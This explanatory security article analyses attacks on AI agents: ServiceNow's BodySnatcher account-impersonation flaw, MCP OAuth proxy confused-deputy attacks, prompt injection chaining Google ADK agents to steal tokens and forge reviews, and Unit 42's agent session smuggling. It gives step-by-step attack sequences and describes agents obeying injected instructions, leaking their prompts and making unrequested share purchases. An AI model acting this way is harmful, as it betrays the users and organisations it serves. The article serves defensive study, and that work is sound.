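ServiceNow intends outside agents to connect through its A2A interface, which accepts only callers that have a ServiceNow account. Costello found that this interface does little more than rewrite each request in Virtual Agent's format and put it in Virtual Agent's queue. The code also showed which topic starts an AI agent. An attacker could therefore avoid the account requirement by naming that topic in a message to the Virtual Agent API. The topic would run any active agent that the impersonated user had permission to use,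 even if the customer had never deployed the agent to a chat channel.

One of the example agents that came with the product could create a record in any table of the customer's database. User accounts are records, and so are the entries that give users their roles. The agent and the administrator role each had the same identifier at every customer, so an attacker did not need to look around inside the target first. Costello's demonstration went as follows:

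1. The attacker sends a message with the shared secret and an administrator's email address. The message asks the agent to create a new user and then make that user an administrator.
2. The provider links the conversation to the real administrator's account, and the agent starts work with that account's permissions.
3. The agent asks for confirmation before it creates the user, because ServiceNow had set this tool to require supervision. The attacker never sees the question, but waits about ten seconds and tells the agent to proceed.
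4. The agent creates the user and asks again before it assigns the role. The attacker sends the same confirmation a second time.
5. The attacker sets a password for the new account through the ordinary "forgot password" page and logs in.

The language model made the one-way connection much more useful to the attacker. Giving the new user a role requires the identifier that the database has just assigned to that user, which the attacker could not see. Because both instructions were in one message, the agent carried the identifier from one step to the next by itself.

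The supervision failed because the agent asked for approval from whoever was in the conversation, who was the impostor. A request sent to the administrator's own logged-in session or phone would have reached the right person.

### Why single sign-on and multi-factor checks never ran

With single sign-on, an employer's login service confirms the identity of its staff to other applications. Multi-factor authentication requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone. Both take effect when somebody logs in, and nobody logged in as the administrator here. The provider attached the conversation directly to the administrator's account, so even a very strict login policy would have had no effect.

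The attacker finally logs in to an account it created. By then the agent already has an administrator's powers. AppOmni argues that requiring everyone to use single sign-on would not have helped much, because the attacker could have told the agent to allow direct logins or to build an interface that needs no login. Requiring a second factor for account linking would have stopped the attack much earlier.

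### Which service is calling, and for which user?

Costello described the secret to TechInformed as a password that integrations such as Slack use to communicate with the API "on behalf of a user". Such a password can show which service is calling, but ServiceNow's new providers also relied on it as evidence that the caller was telling the truth about the user.

ServiceNow already had better ways to identify the service. Its *Configure Message Authentication for inbound communication*, last updated nine months before Costello's report, explains how customers can generate their own secret. It also mentions OAuth and a method in which the caller uses the secret to sign each message instead of sending it. Signing alone would not have prevented this attack, because anyone who knew the shared secret could have produced a valid signature. The secret or key has to belong to one service and one customer.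 Mutual TLS with a separate client certificate for each service would also have worked.

Even then, a genuine service, or someone who stole its secret, could name any employee as the user. To confirm who the user is, ServiceNow needs evidence from the user, which its manual linking procedure provides. As ServiceNow describes it, the chatbot sends the employee to the company's own instance, where they log in and confirm the link. The employer's single sign-on and multi-factor rules can then apply. ServiceNow also documents a second factor for account linking in its text-message integration. Administrators can require one for other providers, but AppOmni warns that changing the setting is not enough unless the linking script performs the check.

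*AuraForge* (2026) describes a related flaw in Sentry, a service that tracks software errors. When a new single sign-on login arrived with the email address of an existing account, Sentry asked for confirmation before linking the two. But its code checked only that the existing account was real, so the check always passed. Four repairs by AI coding agents checked that somebody was logged in, but not that this person owned the account.

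Another solution is for the employer's login service to sign a statement about the user, but the statement also has to identify the user by something more reliable than an email address. Woodruff, an identity specialist at the security company Semperis, tested 104 business applications that accept logins from Microsoft's identity service, Entra ID. An Entra user can have an email address at a domain that their organisation does not own. In nine of the applications, this was enough for an attacker to get into the account of a user at another organisation. The victim's multi-factor checks did not help, because the attacker had logged in properly at a different organisation. Woodruff recommends that applications recognise each user by a permanent identifier together with the login service that issued the statement. Some delegation tokens name both the user and the agent acting for them.

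It would be a mistake to rely on the agent to judge who a user is. In an experiment in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an impostor took the display name of an agent's owner on Discord, a chat service. The agent detected the impersonation in a channel where it had kept track of user IDs. But when the impostor opened a new private channel, the agent relied mostly on the name and tone, and deleted its own memory files when asked.

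| Question | What the attacker supplied | What would have answered it | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which service is calling? | A secret that all customers shared | A secret or key for one service at one customer | Whether the service has named the right user |
| For which user? | An email address | A login and confirmation by the user, or a signed statement with a permanent identifier | Whether the user wants this particular action |

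### Repair, severity and exploitation

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and on 30 October ServiceNow repaired most of the instances it hosts. It replaced the secret and removed the example agent. Customers who run ServiceNow on their own machines had to install updates themselves. ServiceNow published the vulnerability record on 12 January 2026. The Stack reports that ServiceNow had kept its first advisory behind a customer portal and told Costello the delay was to give those customers time to patch.

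MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the official record, gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10 under CVSS 4.0, the standard scoring system. ServiceNow assigned that score itself, and NVD's *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, shows no independent score. The MITRE record classifies the flaw as "execution with unnecessary privileges", which describes the agent's excessive privileges better than it describes the login mistakes.

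ServiceNow said it had no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw before it was fixed, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*. In January 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA also listed exploitation as "none". This is somewhat reassuring, but an attack would have been easy to miss, because conversation logs do not show whether the user was genuine, as Costello told TechInformed. An investigator would have to look for other signs, such as an administrator's request from an unfamiliar network address or a new account with an outside email address.

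### The most severe AI flaw, or an ordinary login bug?

AppOmni called BodySnatcher "the most severe AI-driven security vulnerability uncovered to date". Its main argument was that the attack needed no account, could give the attacker full control of an instance, and affected products used by nearly half of AppOmni's Fortune 100 customers. AppOmni does not say what counts as "AI-driven" or which other flaws it compared BodySnatcher with. It also sells a product that protects ServiceNow's agents, so it benefits if customers are alarmed.

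The Hacker News' *Three CVSS 10.0 ServiceNow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Execute Code* (2026) reported three later flaws in the same AI platform, each with the maximum severity score. They do not show that AppOmni's claim was wrong in January, but anyone who repeats it now needs a reason other than the severity score.

Willing (2026), in *AppOmni Uncovers Agentic AI Security Vulnerability in ServiceNow’s API and Agents*, attributes the attack to traditional problems such as shared secrets and careless account linking, rather than clever prompt injection. Such problems can be disastrous even without an agent. *One Token to rule them all* describes a 2025 flaw in Entra ID, where a researcher combined Microsoft's internal service-to-service tokens with a faulty check in an old interface, which could have given an attacker control of almost every organisation's Entra ID. MITRE's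 *CVE-2025-55241* gives that flaw a severity score of 10, though under an older version of the scale.

The two views are closer than the headline suggests, since AppOmni itself says that agents amplify traditional flaws. The ordinary-bug view is right about the cause, because any competent review of the login design should have caught a universal secret and an unverified email address, whether or not a language model was involved. But the agent made the outcome much worse. Costello could send misleading messages to support staff without it, and the agent made it possible to get an administrator account. Most of that difference came from one tool that could write to any table, which would have been dangerous in a conventional workflow too.

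AppOmni also found an attack on ServiceNow's agents that required no impersonation, so fixing the login would not have stopped it. In earlier tests described by CyberScoop, a user with few permissions hid instructions in a data field. When a more senior user's agent later read the field, it followed the instructions and recruited more powerful agents to help. This worked even with ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection switched on. ServiceNow said the agents were behaving as designed and updated its documentation.

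## A confused deputy in the login flow: proxies for tool servers

An attacker can exploit the process of connecting an agent to an online account before any language model reads a message. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a login attack in which a tool server gets access to a user's account and passes that access to a client the user never approved.

### Why tool servers become login proxies

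Suppose a buyer at the manufacturer wants the purchasing agent to read invoices in an online accounting service. When a user takes part, OAuth normally uses the *authorization code grant*. The agent's software opens the accounting service's login page in the buyer's browser, and the buyer logs in and approves the request on a consent page. The login service then sends the browser to the client's *redirect address* with an *authorization code*, a short-lived value that the client exchanges for an access token. If the code goes to the wrong address, whoever receives it may gain access to the invoices.

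The login service must have the client's ID and redirect address on record before this can start. But agents connect to tool servers that their developers have never heard of, so MCP adopted *dynamic client registration*, in which a program registers itself and receives an ID immediately. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* found that only 27 of 660 login services allowed this, and suggests that the other services' operators want to avoid spam and phishing.

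Many developers get around this with a *proxy*, a tool server that sits between agents and the login service. Agents can register themselves with the proxy, which issues them its own tokens. The proxy is a single client of the accounting service, with one fixed ID that the proxy's operator arranged by hand, so the service cannot identify the agent behind a request.

### The attack, step by step

1. The proxy's operator registers it with the accounting service and receives the fixed client ID.
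2. The buyer connects the purchasing agent through the proxy and approves the request on the accounting service's consent page. The accounting service stores a cookie in the buyer's browser to remember that the buyer approved this client ID.
3. The attacker registers a new client with the proxy and gives a redirect address that the attacker controls.
4. The attacker sends the buyer a link that starts a login for the new client, and the buyer clicks it.
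5. The proxy forwards the login request to the accounting service under its own fixed ID.
6. The accounting service finds the cookie, skips the consent page and sends an authorization code to the proxy.
7. The proxy exchanges this code for a token to the buyer's account, which it keeps. It then creates a code of its own and sends it to the attacker's redirect address.
8. The attacker exchanges the proxy's code for a token that works at the proxy, and uses the proxy's tools to read the buyer's accounts.

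The proxy is the deputy, and its authority is the access the buyer approved in step 2 so that the purchasing agent could read invoices. Nothing checks whether the buyer has also approved the attacker's client. As with Hardy's compiler, the system grants the request based on the deputy's identity, although someone else chose where the result would go.

| Check | Result during the attack |
|---|---|
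| TLS | Passes, because the buyer's browser connects to the genuine proxy and accounting service |
| The user's login | Passes, because the buyer really is logged in |
| Redirect address | Passes, because the attacker registered this address |
| PKCE, which confirms that the client finishing a login also started it | Passes, because the attacker's client did both |
| Token audience | Passes, because the attacker wants a token for the proxy and receives one |
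| The user's approval of this client | Missing |

The accounting service cannot make the missing check because every request reaches it under the same ID. Even if it asked for consent every time, its consent page would show the name of the proxy, which the buyer already trusts.

### Repairs, and ways around them

The main fix is for the proxy to ask for consent itself. MCP's guidance requires the proxy to keep a list of the clients each user has approved and to check it before forwarding a login. This stops the attack at step 5, because the buyer has never approved the attacker's client. If the proxy stores approvals in a cookie, the cookie has to name the client, because a cookie that records only that the buyer has consented would recreate the original fault inside the proxy.

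The buyer can still make a mistake on the new consent page. The page must show the client's name, the permissions it requests and the redirect address, but Obsidian Security found that some proxies showed a generic prompt without the name or address. The address is more useful than the name, because a client that registers itself supplies its own name.

Obsidian Security then found a way around the consent page. The attacker starts a login in their own browser, approves their own client and stops when the proxy redirects them to the accounting service. They send that redirect link to the buyer, whose browser goes straight to step 6. The proxy's record of consent comes from the attacker's approval.

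To prevent this, the proxy ties each login to one browser with a *state value*, a random value that it sends to the accounting service and gets back with the reply. The proxy also stores this value in the user's browser session, but only after the user has approved the client. If it stored the value earlier, an attacker could again skip the consent page. When the reply arrives, the proxy compares the returned value with the one in the browser session. The buyer's browser has no matching value, so the proxy stops at step 7 and never issues its code.

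This protection works only if the attacker cannot plant a cookie in the buyer's browser. Someone who controls another subdomain of the proxy's domain may be able to do that, and the two values would then match because both came from the attacker. Obsidian Security showed this with the tool server of Wix, a website builder, but simulated control of the subdomain on Obsidian's own machine, so the test exposed a weakness in the cookie rather than an attack ready to use against Wix's customers. Adding a special prefix to the cookie's name fixes the weakness by making browsers tie the cookie to one exact host.

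MCP's guidance also requires the proxy to reject any request whose redirect address differs at all from the registered one. This stops a variant of the attack listed above, in which the attacker uses the purchasing agent's client ID, which the buyer has already approved, and substitutes a different address to receive the code in step 7. It wouldn't stop the original attack, because there the attacker uses the address they registered in step 3. Per-client consent makes this check more important, because it gives attackers a reason to use an ID that the buyer has already approved.

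This check is easy to forget. OSV's *GHSA-4pc9-x2fx-p7vj* (2025) records that Cloudflare's OAuth library failed to compare the address with the client's registered list. According to a note in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-4143* (2025), the library's author thought about the requirement a lot during the design but mistakenly left it out of the code.

Some operators also restrict which redirect addresses a client can register, for example to the user's own machine or a list of approved domains. This blocks step 3, and Obsidian Security considers it effective. But a legitimate agent from an unlisted company can't connect until someone adds the company's domain, which removes much of the convenience of self-registration.

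### Flaws in deployed servers

Obsidian Security reported several flaws of this kind to well-known organisations in July and August 2025, and the vendors fixed them in late September. One was in the tool server of the payments company Square. Square's proxy had its own consent page, but an attacker could approve the client there and then send the second link to a merchant. If the merchant had connected to the tool server before, one click gave the attacker the permissions the merchant had granted earlier. In the demonstration, these let the attacker read transaction history and bank account details.

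Square had already responded to a report of the flaw by restricting redirect addresses at registration. But the restriction applied only to new clients, so an attacker who had registered a client earlier could still use it. A fix at step 3 has to cover existing registrations too.

A second server, which Obsidian Security does not name, was easier to attack. It had no consent page, and the company's login service treated the proxy as trusted and skipped its own consent page. The proxy also put the client's redirect address inside the state value, where an attacker could change it without registering a client.

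Shared software can spread the same mistake to many operators. GitLab's *GHSA-c2jp-c369-7pvx* (2025) describes an account takeover through the login integration in FastMCP, a popular framework for building tool servers. In its example, the FastMCP server issues the authorization itself because Microsoft's Entra ID does not support self-registration.

Another FastMCP flaw followed in March 2026, four months after MCP had updated its guidance. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27124* (2026) explains that the proxy did not properly verify consent when GitHub sent back an authorization code, and that GitHub skips its consent page for clients a user has approved before. Safety's *CVE-2026-27124* (2026) adds that the proxy did not check whether the same browser had completed the consent step. Obsidian Security had exploited the same gap at Square. OSV's *CVE-2026-27124* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.2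 out of 10 and lists versions before 3.2.0 as affected.

### Token passthrough is a different fault

In the proxy attack, each token goes to the service that should accept it. In *token passthrough*, however, a tool server accepts a token issued for another service and forwards it to that service unchanged.

For example, the purchasing agent might send the tool server a token for the accounting service, and the tool server might attach it, unchecked, to its own requests. The accounting service would accept the token but could wrongly treat it as already checked by the tool server. Its logs might also show the requests as coming from the wrong program, which would make an incident harder to investigate. Anyone who had stolen such a token could use the tool server to reach the accounting service's data.

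None of this requires a consent cookie or a malicious link, and per-client consent would not fix it. MCP's audience rules forbid token passthrough, but Obsidian Security lists this ban as one reason developers build proxies. A developer who builds a proxy to avoid passthrough then faces the consent problem.

A server can have both faults. At the unnamed company, the token the proxy issued contained the user's name and access key for the service behind the proxy. An attacker who obtained the token could call that service directly.

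### Resource indicators

A tool server can check a token's audience only if the authorization server could identify the intended audience when it issued the token. *Resource indicators*, defined in the internet standard RFC 8707, let the client specify that audience.

Suppose the bearing supplier runs one tool server for stock levels and another for payments, and both rely on the same authorization server. To check stock, the purchasing agent puts the stock server's address in a field called "resource", both when it requests authorization and when it exchanges the authorization code for a token. The authorization server then issues a token with that address as its audience. If an intruder on the stock server tries the token at the payments server, the payments server rejects it because the audience doesn't match its own address.

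The Model Context Protocol requires the agent to send this field even if the authorization server does not support it, in which case the field has no effect. An authorization server can also issue a token for the wrong audience. GitLab's *CVE-2025-69196* (2026) describes how FastMCP's proxy ignored the address the client had requested and used a general address from its own settings, so a token could work at more than one tool server.

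Resource indicators do not prevent the proxy attack, because the attacker wants a token for the proxy and the attacker's client can truthfully name the proxy as the resource.

### How MCP's rules changed

MCP launched in November 2024 without an authorization framework, so developers had to devise their own (Dhamsania, 2026, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*). The first framework came in March 2025 and was based on OAuth 2.1, a draft update of the OAuth standard.

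That version of the rules helped to create the problem. Model Context Protocol (2025) set out the proxy design, in which a tool server is a client of one login service and issues its own tokens to agents, and strongly recommended self-registration. Its specific requirements for such proxies included validating redirect addresses and storing credentials securely, but did not include asking for consent for each client. A developer could meet those requirements and still build a proxy open to the attack.

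In June, Model Context Protocol (2025) reclassified tool servers as *resource servers*, which check tokens that an authorization server has issued. It required clients to use resource indicators, to stop malicious servers from obtaining tokens for other services, and added a page of security best practices. Obsidian Security argues that most companies did not follow the new model and kept using proxies, because their login services still refused self-registration.

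The November revision added an alternative called a *client ID metadata document* (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The client publishes a file with its name and redirect addresses on a website, and uses the file's web address as its ID. The login service fetches the file and checks the redirect address in the request against those listed. Self-registration remained as a fallback. The security guidance also changed in November, and Obsidian Security says the new version explicitly covers the flaws the company had reported.

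On 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) deprecated self-registration. New software should not adopt it, but it stays in the specification for at least twelve months and remains available for login services that do not support metadata documents. The revision also requires clients to keep credentials from each authorization server separate, and it introduced the name check against mix-up attacks. These attacks are more common in MCP because one client typically deals with many servers (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

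Metadata documents alone do not fix the vulnerability in a proxy, because an attacker can publish a valid file on their own domain. A proxy that accepts this file without asking the buyer would still forward the login under its fixed ID. The file gives the consent page a domain to show, which is harder to fake than a name. However, the file cannot stop one program on a user's computer from posing as another when the redirect address points to that computer, so the Model Context Protocol recommends an extra warning in that case.

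The larger benefit would come if login services accepted metadata documents directly. Agents could then identify themselves to the accounting service, which would see a different ID for each client and could record consent for each one separately. A proxy with a shared ID would be unnecessary. Obsidian Security expects more companies to build tool servers this way, but only 3 of the 78 MCP authorization servers it tested supported the documents.

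### What measurements of deployed servers show

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed count. It confirmed 7,973 live tool servers on the public internet, of which 3,233 (about 41%) offered their tools without any authentication. This does not by itself break MCP's rules, since authorization is optional. Most of the open servers in the study's sample were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 internal records with customers' names and contact details.

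OAuth was used by 2,428 of the servers, and 1,118 of those advertised self-registration. The researchers tested 119 of these from start to finish and found at least one flaw in every one. In 114, anyone could register a client with any redirect address. In 81, the authorization server accepted logins without PKCE or with a weakened form of it. In 72, the consent page did not show the redirect address, and 28 failed to enforce exact matching of redirect addresses.

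These 119 servers are not a representative sample of all tool servers. The researchers could test only servers that supported self-registration, and they had to leave out 316 with strict corporate access controls. The rate among all OAuth servers could be much lower.

The figure of 114 also needs careful interpretation. A service that lets unknown clients register will receive unknown addresses, and in the study's own example the victim still had to complete the consent process. A clear consent page would give that person a fair chance to refuse. The proxy attack is worse because nobody asks the victim for consent. Of the 119 servers studied, 81 connected users to an outside service through a similar two-stage login. However, none of the study's nine flaw types specifically covers whether a proxy records consent for each client, so we cannot tell from it how many servers were open to the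 whole attack.

The study also predates the July 2026 revision. Kale (2026) reports in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that all four main development kits supported the revision by the end of the first day. But a new kit does not change a server that is already running, and Dhamsania warns that servers built in MCP's first year probably still rely on assumptions that have since been dropped from the rules.

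## A confused deputy made of two agents: Google's ADK repository

In the login-proxy attack, the deputy was an ordinary program that forwarded requests under its own ID. Language models can be deputies too, and one model can pass an attacker's request to another. *I'll Just Call You*, by Lisichkin (2026) of the security company Pillar Security, describes how an outsider could get an AI agent with few permissions to start a second agent that Google had reserved for trusted people.

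Both agents worked on google/adk-python, the public GitHub repository that holds the code for Google's Agent Development Kit. Many companies build their own agents with this kit, so malicious code in it could spread to all of them.

### Two kinds of agent

Anyone with a GitHub account can open an *issue* to report a problem in a public repository, or a *pull request* to propose a change to the code. The project's maintainers decide which changes to merge. GitHub can start an automated *workflow* when something happens in the repository, such as a new comment. The workflow runs on a temporary machine called a *runner*.

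Google used such workflows to run two kinds of agent:

| | Triage agent | Gemini agents |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Checks new pull requests against the contribution guidelines and labels them | Review pull requests or follow other instructions |
| Who can start it | Anyone who opens a pull request | An owner, member or collaborator, with a comment that begins with a set command |
| Intended tools | Read a pull request, comment on it, label it | A restricted set of GitHub functions |
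| Posts as | adk-bot, a user account with Collaborator status | GitHub's standard bot for workflows |

Similar agents sorted issues and answered discussions. In *security*, a proposed change to the repository, DevVaibhav07 (2026) reported opening an issue and a discussion from an account with no ties to the project. Each post started an agent. The triage agent then replied to the proposed change itself, with "Collaborator" next to adk-bot's name.

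### How a comment got past the gate

To let the triage agent post as adk-bot, Google gave its workflow a *personal access token*, a credential that lets a program act as a particular user. The attack used that account as follows:

1. An outsider opens a pull request with an instruction to the triage agent in its description.
2. The triage agent follows the instruction and posts a comment that begins with the Gemini command and continues with the attacker's request.
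3. GitHub records the comment as the work of adk-bot, a collaborator.
4. The gate in front of the Gemini agents checks the opening words and the author's status. Both are correct, so it starts a Gemini agent.
5. The Gemini agent takes the rest of the comment as its instructions.

The choice of credential also let the triage agent's comment start another workflow. GitHub normally gives each workflow run a temporary token, and a comment posted with that token does not start another workflow. GitHub's *Triggering a workflow* explains that this rule, which has a few exceptions, prevents workflows from starting each other by accident. The rule does not cover personal access tokens, which GitHub suggests to developers who want one workflow to start another.

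No authentication check failed. The token was genuine, adk-bot was a collaborator, and nobody had altered the comment. As with Hardy's compiler, the request came from one party and the authority to carry it out came from another. GitHub recorded which account had posted the comment, but not that its wording came from a stranger's pull request.

Lisichkin tested the hand-off in a copy of the setup. At first the model ignored the hidden instruction and kept to its guidelines. It complied once Lisichkin presented the Gemini comment as a routine step that those guidelines required. Lisichkin does not say how often this worked.

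### What the second agent could do for an attacker

Google intended the Gemini agents to use only their restricted GitHub functions. But the configuration did not limit the agents' built-in tools, so they could also run any command on the runner. An attacker could tell an agent to read the job's temporary token from the runner and use it directly.

The token could not change code, but it could write to issues and pull requests. Lisichkin thought this permission was weak until another security researcher pointed out in a post that it includes editing and deleting what other people have written. An attacker could change a maintainer's comment and leave the maintainer's name on it. The token could also submit and dismiss reviews.

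In Lisichkin's scenario, the attacker makes some honest contributions to gain trust, then opens a pull request that mixes a real fix with malicious code. A maintainer looks at it and asks a colleague for a review. The attacker then opens a second pull request containing the hidden instruction, and uses the stolen token to tamper with the first. The attacker rewrites the maintainer's comment as an approval of the code and a request for Gemini to check it, then posts a favourable review as GitHub's bot. Finally, the attacker cancels the request for a human review and adds a label that marks the change as approved. The page now appears to show that a maintainer requested an automated review and that the code passed.

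Lisichkin staged this in a test project, using test accounts as the maintainers. Evidence from Google's repository covers only parts of the chain. Another researcher had already made the triage agent post a chosen phrase, and GitHub's bot had once approved changes after a collaborator asked Gemini for a review. Lisichkin did not report running the whole chain against Google's repository or testing whether a real maintainer would merge the code. GitHub marks edited comments and keeps their earlier versions, so a careful maintainer might have noticed the edit.

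Pillar Security calls this the first real case of one agent exploiting another in a production system. Lisichkin's abstract for the hacker conference DEF CON, *I'll just call you*, describes it as "one of the first documented" paths of this kind towards a software supply-chain compromise. Lisichkin's description fits the evidence better, because the agents and their settings were real but the attack took place in a laboratory.

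### Google's response and a second flaw

Lisichkin reported the flaw on 2 June 2026, and Google accepted the report the next day. It hardened the repository and credited Lisichkin on its Honorable Mentions page, but paid no reward. Google said that a maintainer would still have had to merge the malicious change, and that its programme does not reward supply-chain attacks that need social engineering.

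Google was right that the token could not put code into the project. But the attack forged the record a maintainer would use to decide whether to merge, so the maintainer is a weaker safeguard than Google implied.

Around the time of the first report, Google added automation with the same weakness to the repository. One workflow analysed issues from outsiders and posted comments as adk-bot. Another wrote code to fix an issue when a trusted person commented with a specific command. An outsider could hide an instruction in an issue that made the first workflow post that command, which would start the second.

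This path exposed more valuable credentials, because the runner held adk-bot's personal access token and a key to a Google Cloud account. The agent that wrote the fixes could run only commands that began with `git` or `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool. But Git can launch other programs, and nothing checked the files that the agent wrote, so an attacker could have the agent write a script and run it through Git. Lisichkin showed the theft of the token in a video, but could not tell from outside whether the token allowed changes to the project's main code.

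Lisichkin reported this flaw on 5 June, and by 2 July Google had removed the affected workflows. Google later confirmed that the cloud key gave access to services including Vertex AI, its platform for AI models, in a project used only to manage GitHub. It rated the impact as reduced because code goes through a separate internal import and review before reaching the codebase. When Lisichkin published the account on 3 August, Google had not yet decided on a reward for the second report.

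Pillar Security's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* describes a related attack on another Google tool, in which a public issue led to editing rights over a whole Google Cloud project.

### Why separate reviews missed the combined path

Suppose a security team reviews the triage agent alone. It can read public pull requests, label them and comment on them. The worst result seems to be a silly or offensive comment, which a maintainer can delete. The team then reviews the Gemini agents and finds that they can do more, but only trusted people can start them. Both conclusions are reasonable, but the team misses the attack because it reviewed the agents separately.

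A comment's effects depend on which programs react to it, so it is a mistake to treat comments as harmless output. In this repository, anyone who could comment as a collaborator could also start every workflow that accepts a collaborator's command. The triage agent's authority therefore included everything the Gemini agents could do, in addition to its own three tools.

A review can find such paths if it covers the whole repository. The team lists every agent, what can start it and where it can write, then draws an arrow from one agent to another wherever the first agent's output can start the second or be read by it. The team then marks the agents that read text from strangers and follows the arrows from them. Any agent on these paths may receive a stranger's instructions, even if a gate is supposed to prevent that. For a handful of workflow files this takes an afternoon, but the map goes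 out of date whenever somebody adds a workflow, as Google did here within days.

Lisichkin argues that each part of the system was defensible on its own and that the fault lay in how they fitted together, but this slightly understates the problems with the parts. Reviewers should have caught the Gemini agents' unrestricted tools in an ordinary review, and they could have questioned why adk-bot, a program that reads strangers' text, needed a collaborator's account. Restricting these tools would have made the attack much less useful, because the restricted GitHub functions could not dismiss reviews. But the triage agent could still have started the Gemini agents, so an attacker could have used the same route if another tool were misconfigured.

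### When the agents belong to different companies

Google ran both agents here, and the attacker came from outside. The same thing could happen between two companies, such as the manufacturer and its bearing supplier. A stranger could send the supplier's sales agent an enquiry with a hidden instruction, which the sales agent then repeats in a message to the manufacturer's purchasing agent. The usual connection checks would pass, because the message does come from the supplier. The supplier is honest, unlike the hostile partner who uses a conversation to mislead the other side's agent.

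The manufacturer would also find it harder to discover the path, because neither company can inspect the other's agent. Google could read both agents' settings and trace the whole path itself. It could also repair both ends, which neither company could do.

Attacking a company's private agent would be harder in some ways, though, because the attacker would usually have to guess how it responds to messages. Lisichkin could look up the exact command and the rule behind the gate in the public ADK repository. Also, adk-bot had the same status as human colleagues, whereas a partner's agent would normally have its own client ID, and the manufacturer can give that ID narrow permissions. The manufacturer loses that advantage if its agent treats any message from an approved supplier as an instruction.

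### Which defences would have worked

Lisichkin recommends giving each agent its own narrow identity instead of a human user's account. The gate could then have distinguished adk-bot from a maintainer. The gate also has to refuse commands from agents that read public text, because GitHub lets automated apps with their own tokens start workflows.

Administrators can now write such rules centrally with GitHub's *Workflow execution protections*, which is still in public preview. They can list the individual users, roles or trusted automation allowed to start workflows, and GitHub checks the list before each run (GitHub, 2026). A rule that admitted everyone with adk-bot's role would still admit adk-bot, so the vulnerability would remain.

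Labelling text with its source addresses the cause more directly, but the label has to stay attached when an agent rewrites the text. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a filter that ranks content by its author and by whether a maintainer has endorsed it, and hides low-ranked content from an agent. Anything a collaborator writes counts as "approved", so the filter would have given adk-bot's comment a high rank even though a stranger had dictated it. GitHub Next acknowledges that a stolen maintainer account would cause the same problem, but this attacker did not need to steal an account.

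The theory behind the filter includes a better rule, that an agent may not write to anything ranked as more trustworthy than itself. If the triage agent took on the rank of the least trusted text it had read, its comments could never count as approved. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* warns of the same danger in shared storage, where a trusted run may use data from a less trusted agent without checking its origin. Under this rule, other agents would have to ignore the triage agent's useful comments too, but that seems a small loss in this repository, where the comments mostly tell contributors what is missing from their pull requests.

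Filters on particular words are a weaker substitute. GitHub's *Command Triggers* recommends using a cleaned version of each issue or comment, in which mentions and bot commands no longer work. This stops an agent from copying a working command, but a model can still write one from a description, so the agent's output needs checking too. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a design in which the agent never holds credentials and, after it has finished, fixed programs examine everything it proposes to post. Withholding credentials would have protected the Gemini agent's token, but the output checks would have stopped the triage agent's comment only if they looked for commands to other agents.

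The Gemini agents already required a form of human approval, since a trusted person was supposed to type the command, but this failed because an agent could type it too. As in the ServiceNow case, the request for confirmation should go to the person's own login session, and no agent should hold that person's credentials. GitHub also lets maintainers add an approval label to let an agent read an outsider's text. Because the ADK triage agent could add labels, only people should be able to apply the approval label.

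The person who approves also needs evidence that no agent can alter. For a pull request, that means the code itself and a record of reviews that agents cannot edit or dismiss. Google's separate internal review is a good example if its reviewers examine the code themselves instead of relying on the approvals shown on GitHub. But people can become careless when they have too many requests to approve. GitHub now holds suspicious workflow runs until a repository owner approves them, and TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* advises owners to escalate unclear cases instead of approving them to clear the queue.

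## A hostile partner with valid credentials: session smuggling between agents

In the ADK case, a stranger's words reached the second agent through a legitimate one. A business partner can send messages to the agent directly, because it already has a connection and the credentials to use it. Suppose the bearing supplier is a real company with a real contract, and it uses its sales agent to find out how much the manufacturer is willing to pay. Its certificate and client credentials are valid, and its messages come from the agent that its card describes. The supplier would pass mutual TLS, audience checks and sender binding, as well as stricter versions of them, because it isn't lying about its identity.

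The partner may also have been honest when the manufacturer approved it. Its operator can later change how the agent behaves, or an intruder can take it over, and the credentials will look the same as before.

### Unit 42's two demonstrations

In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attack it calls *agent session smuggling*, in which a malicious agent uses an open session to slip extra instructions between a legitimate request and its answer. The team built two demonstrations with A2A and Google's Agent Development Kit, according to eSecurity Planet's *When AI Agents Go Rogue*.

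The victim in both was a financial assistant that could look up a user's investments and buy shares. It sometimes passed work to a research assistant, a remote agent that the attacker controlled. A2A sessions keep their state, so both agents can refer back to earlier messages, and a remote agent can ask for details before it finishes a long task. The attack used that feature:

1. The user asks the financial assistant for their portfolio and profile, and then for a briefing on AI market news.
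2. The financial assistant passes the news request to the research assistant.
3. The research assistant replies with what looks like a clarifying question. The financial assistant answers, and the exchange repeats.
4. The research assistant finally delivers the briefing, which the financial assistant shows to the user.

In the first demonstration, the research assistant's questions gradually led the financial assistant to reveal the user's earlier conversation, its instructions, and the names and technical descriptions of its tools. The financial assistant's log contains 17 entries between the request for news and the briefing. In the second demonstration, the research assistant presented its instructions as further requirements for processing the request, and the financial assistant bought ten shares the user had not asked for. This demonstration assumed the attacker already knew about the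 trading tool, which the first attack could reveal.

The user received a normal briefing both times. Unit 42 saw the extra messages only because it used a developer interface that displays every internal step. An ordinary chat window would probably show just the final answer.

The purchase was a confused-deputy attack, so the financial assistant's token would have passed a check at the trading service. The assistant was the right program and had the right permission.

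These demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but Unit 42 gives no success rate and had not seen the attack used in practice. It built both agents itself and let the financial assistant trade without anyone's approval, which a careful bank would not allow.

### Whether A2A is at fault

Unit 42 says its research "does not reveal any vulnerability in the A2A protocol itself". The attack exploits one agent's trust in another, and it would work over any protocol that supports a conversation with memory. Unit 42 considers the risk lower when one administrator controls all the agents.

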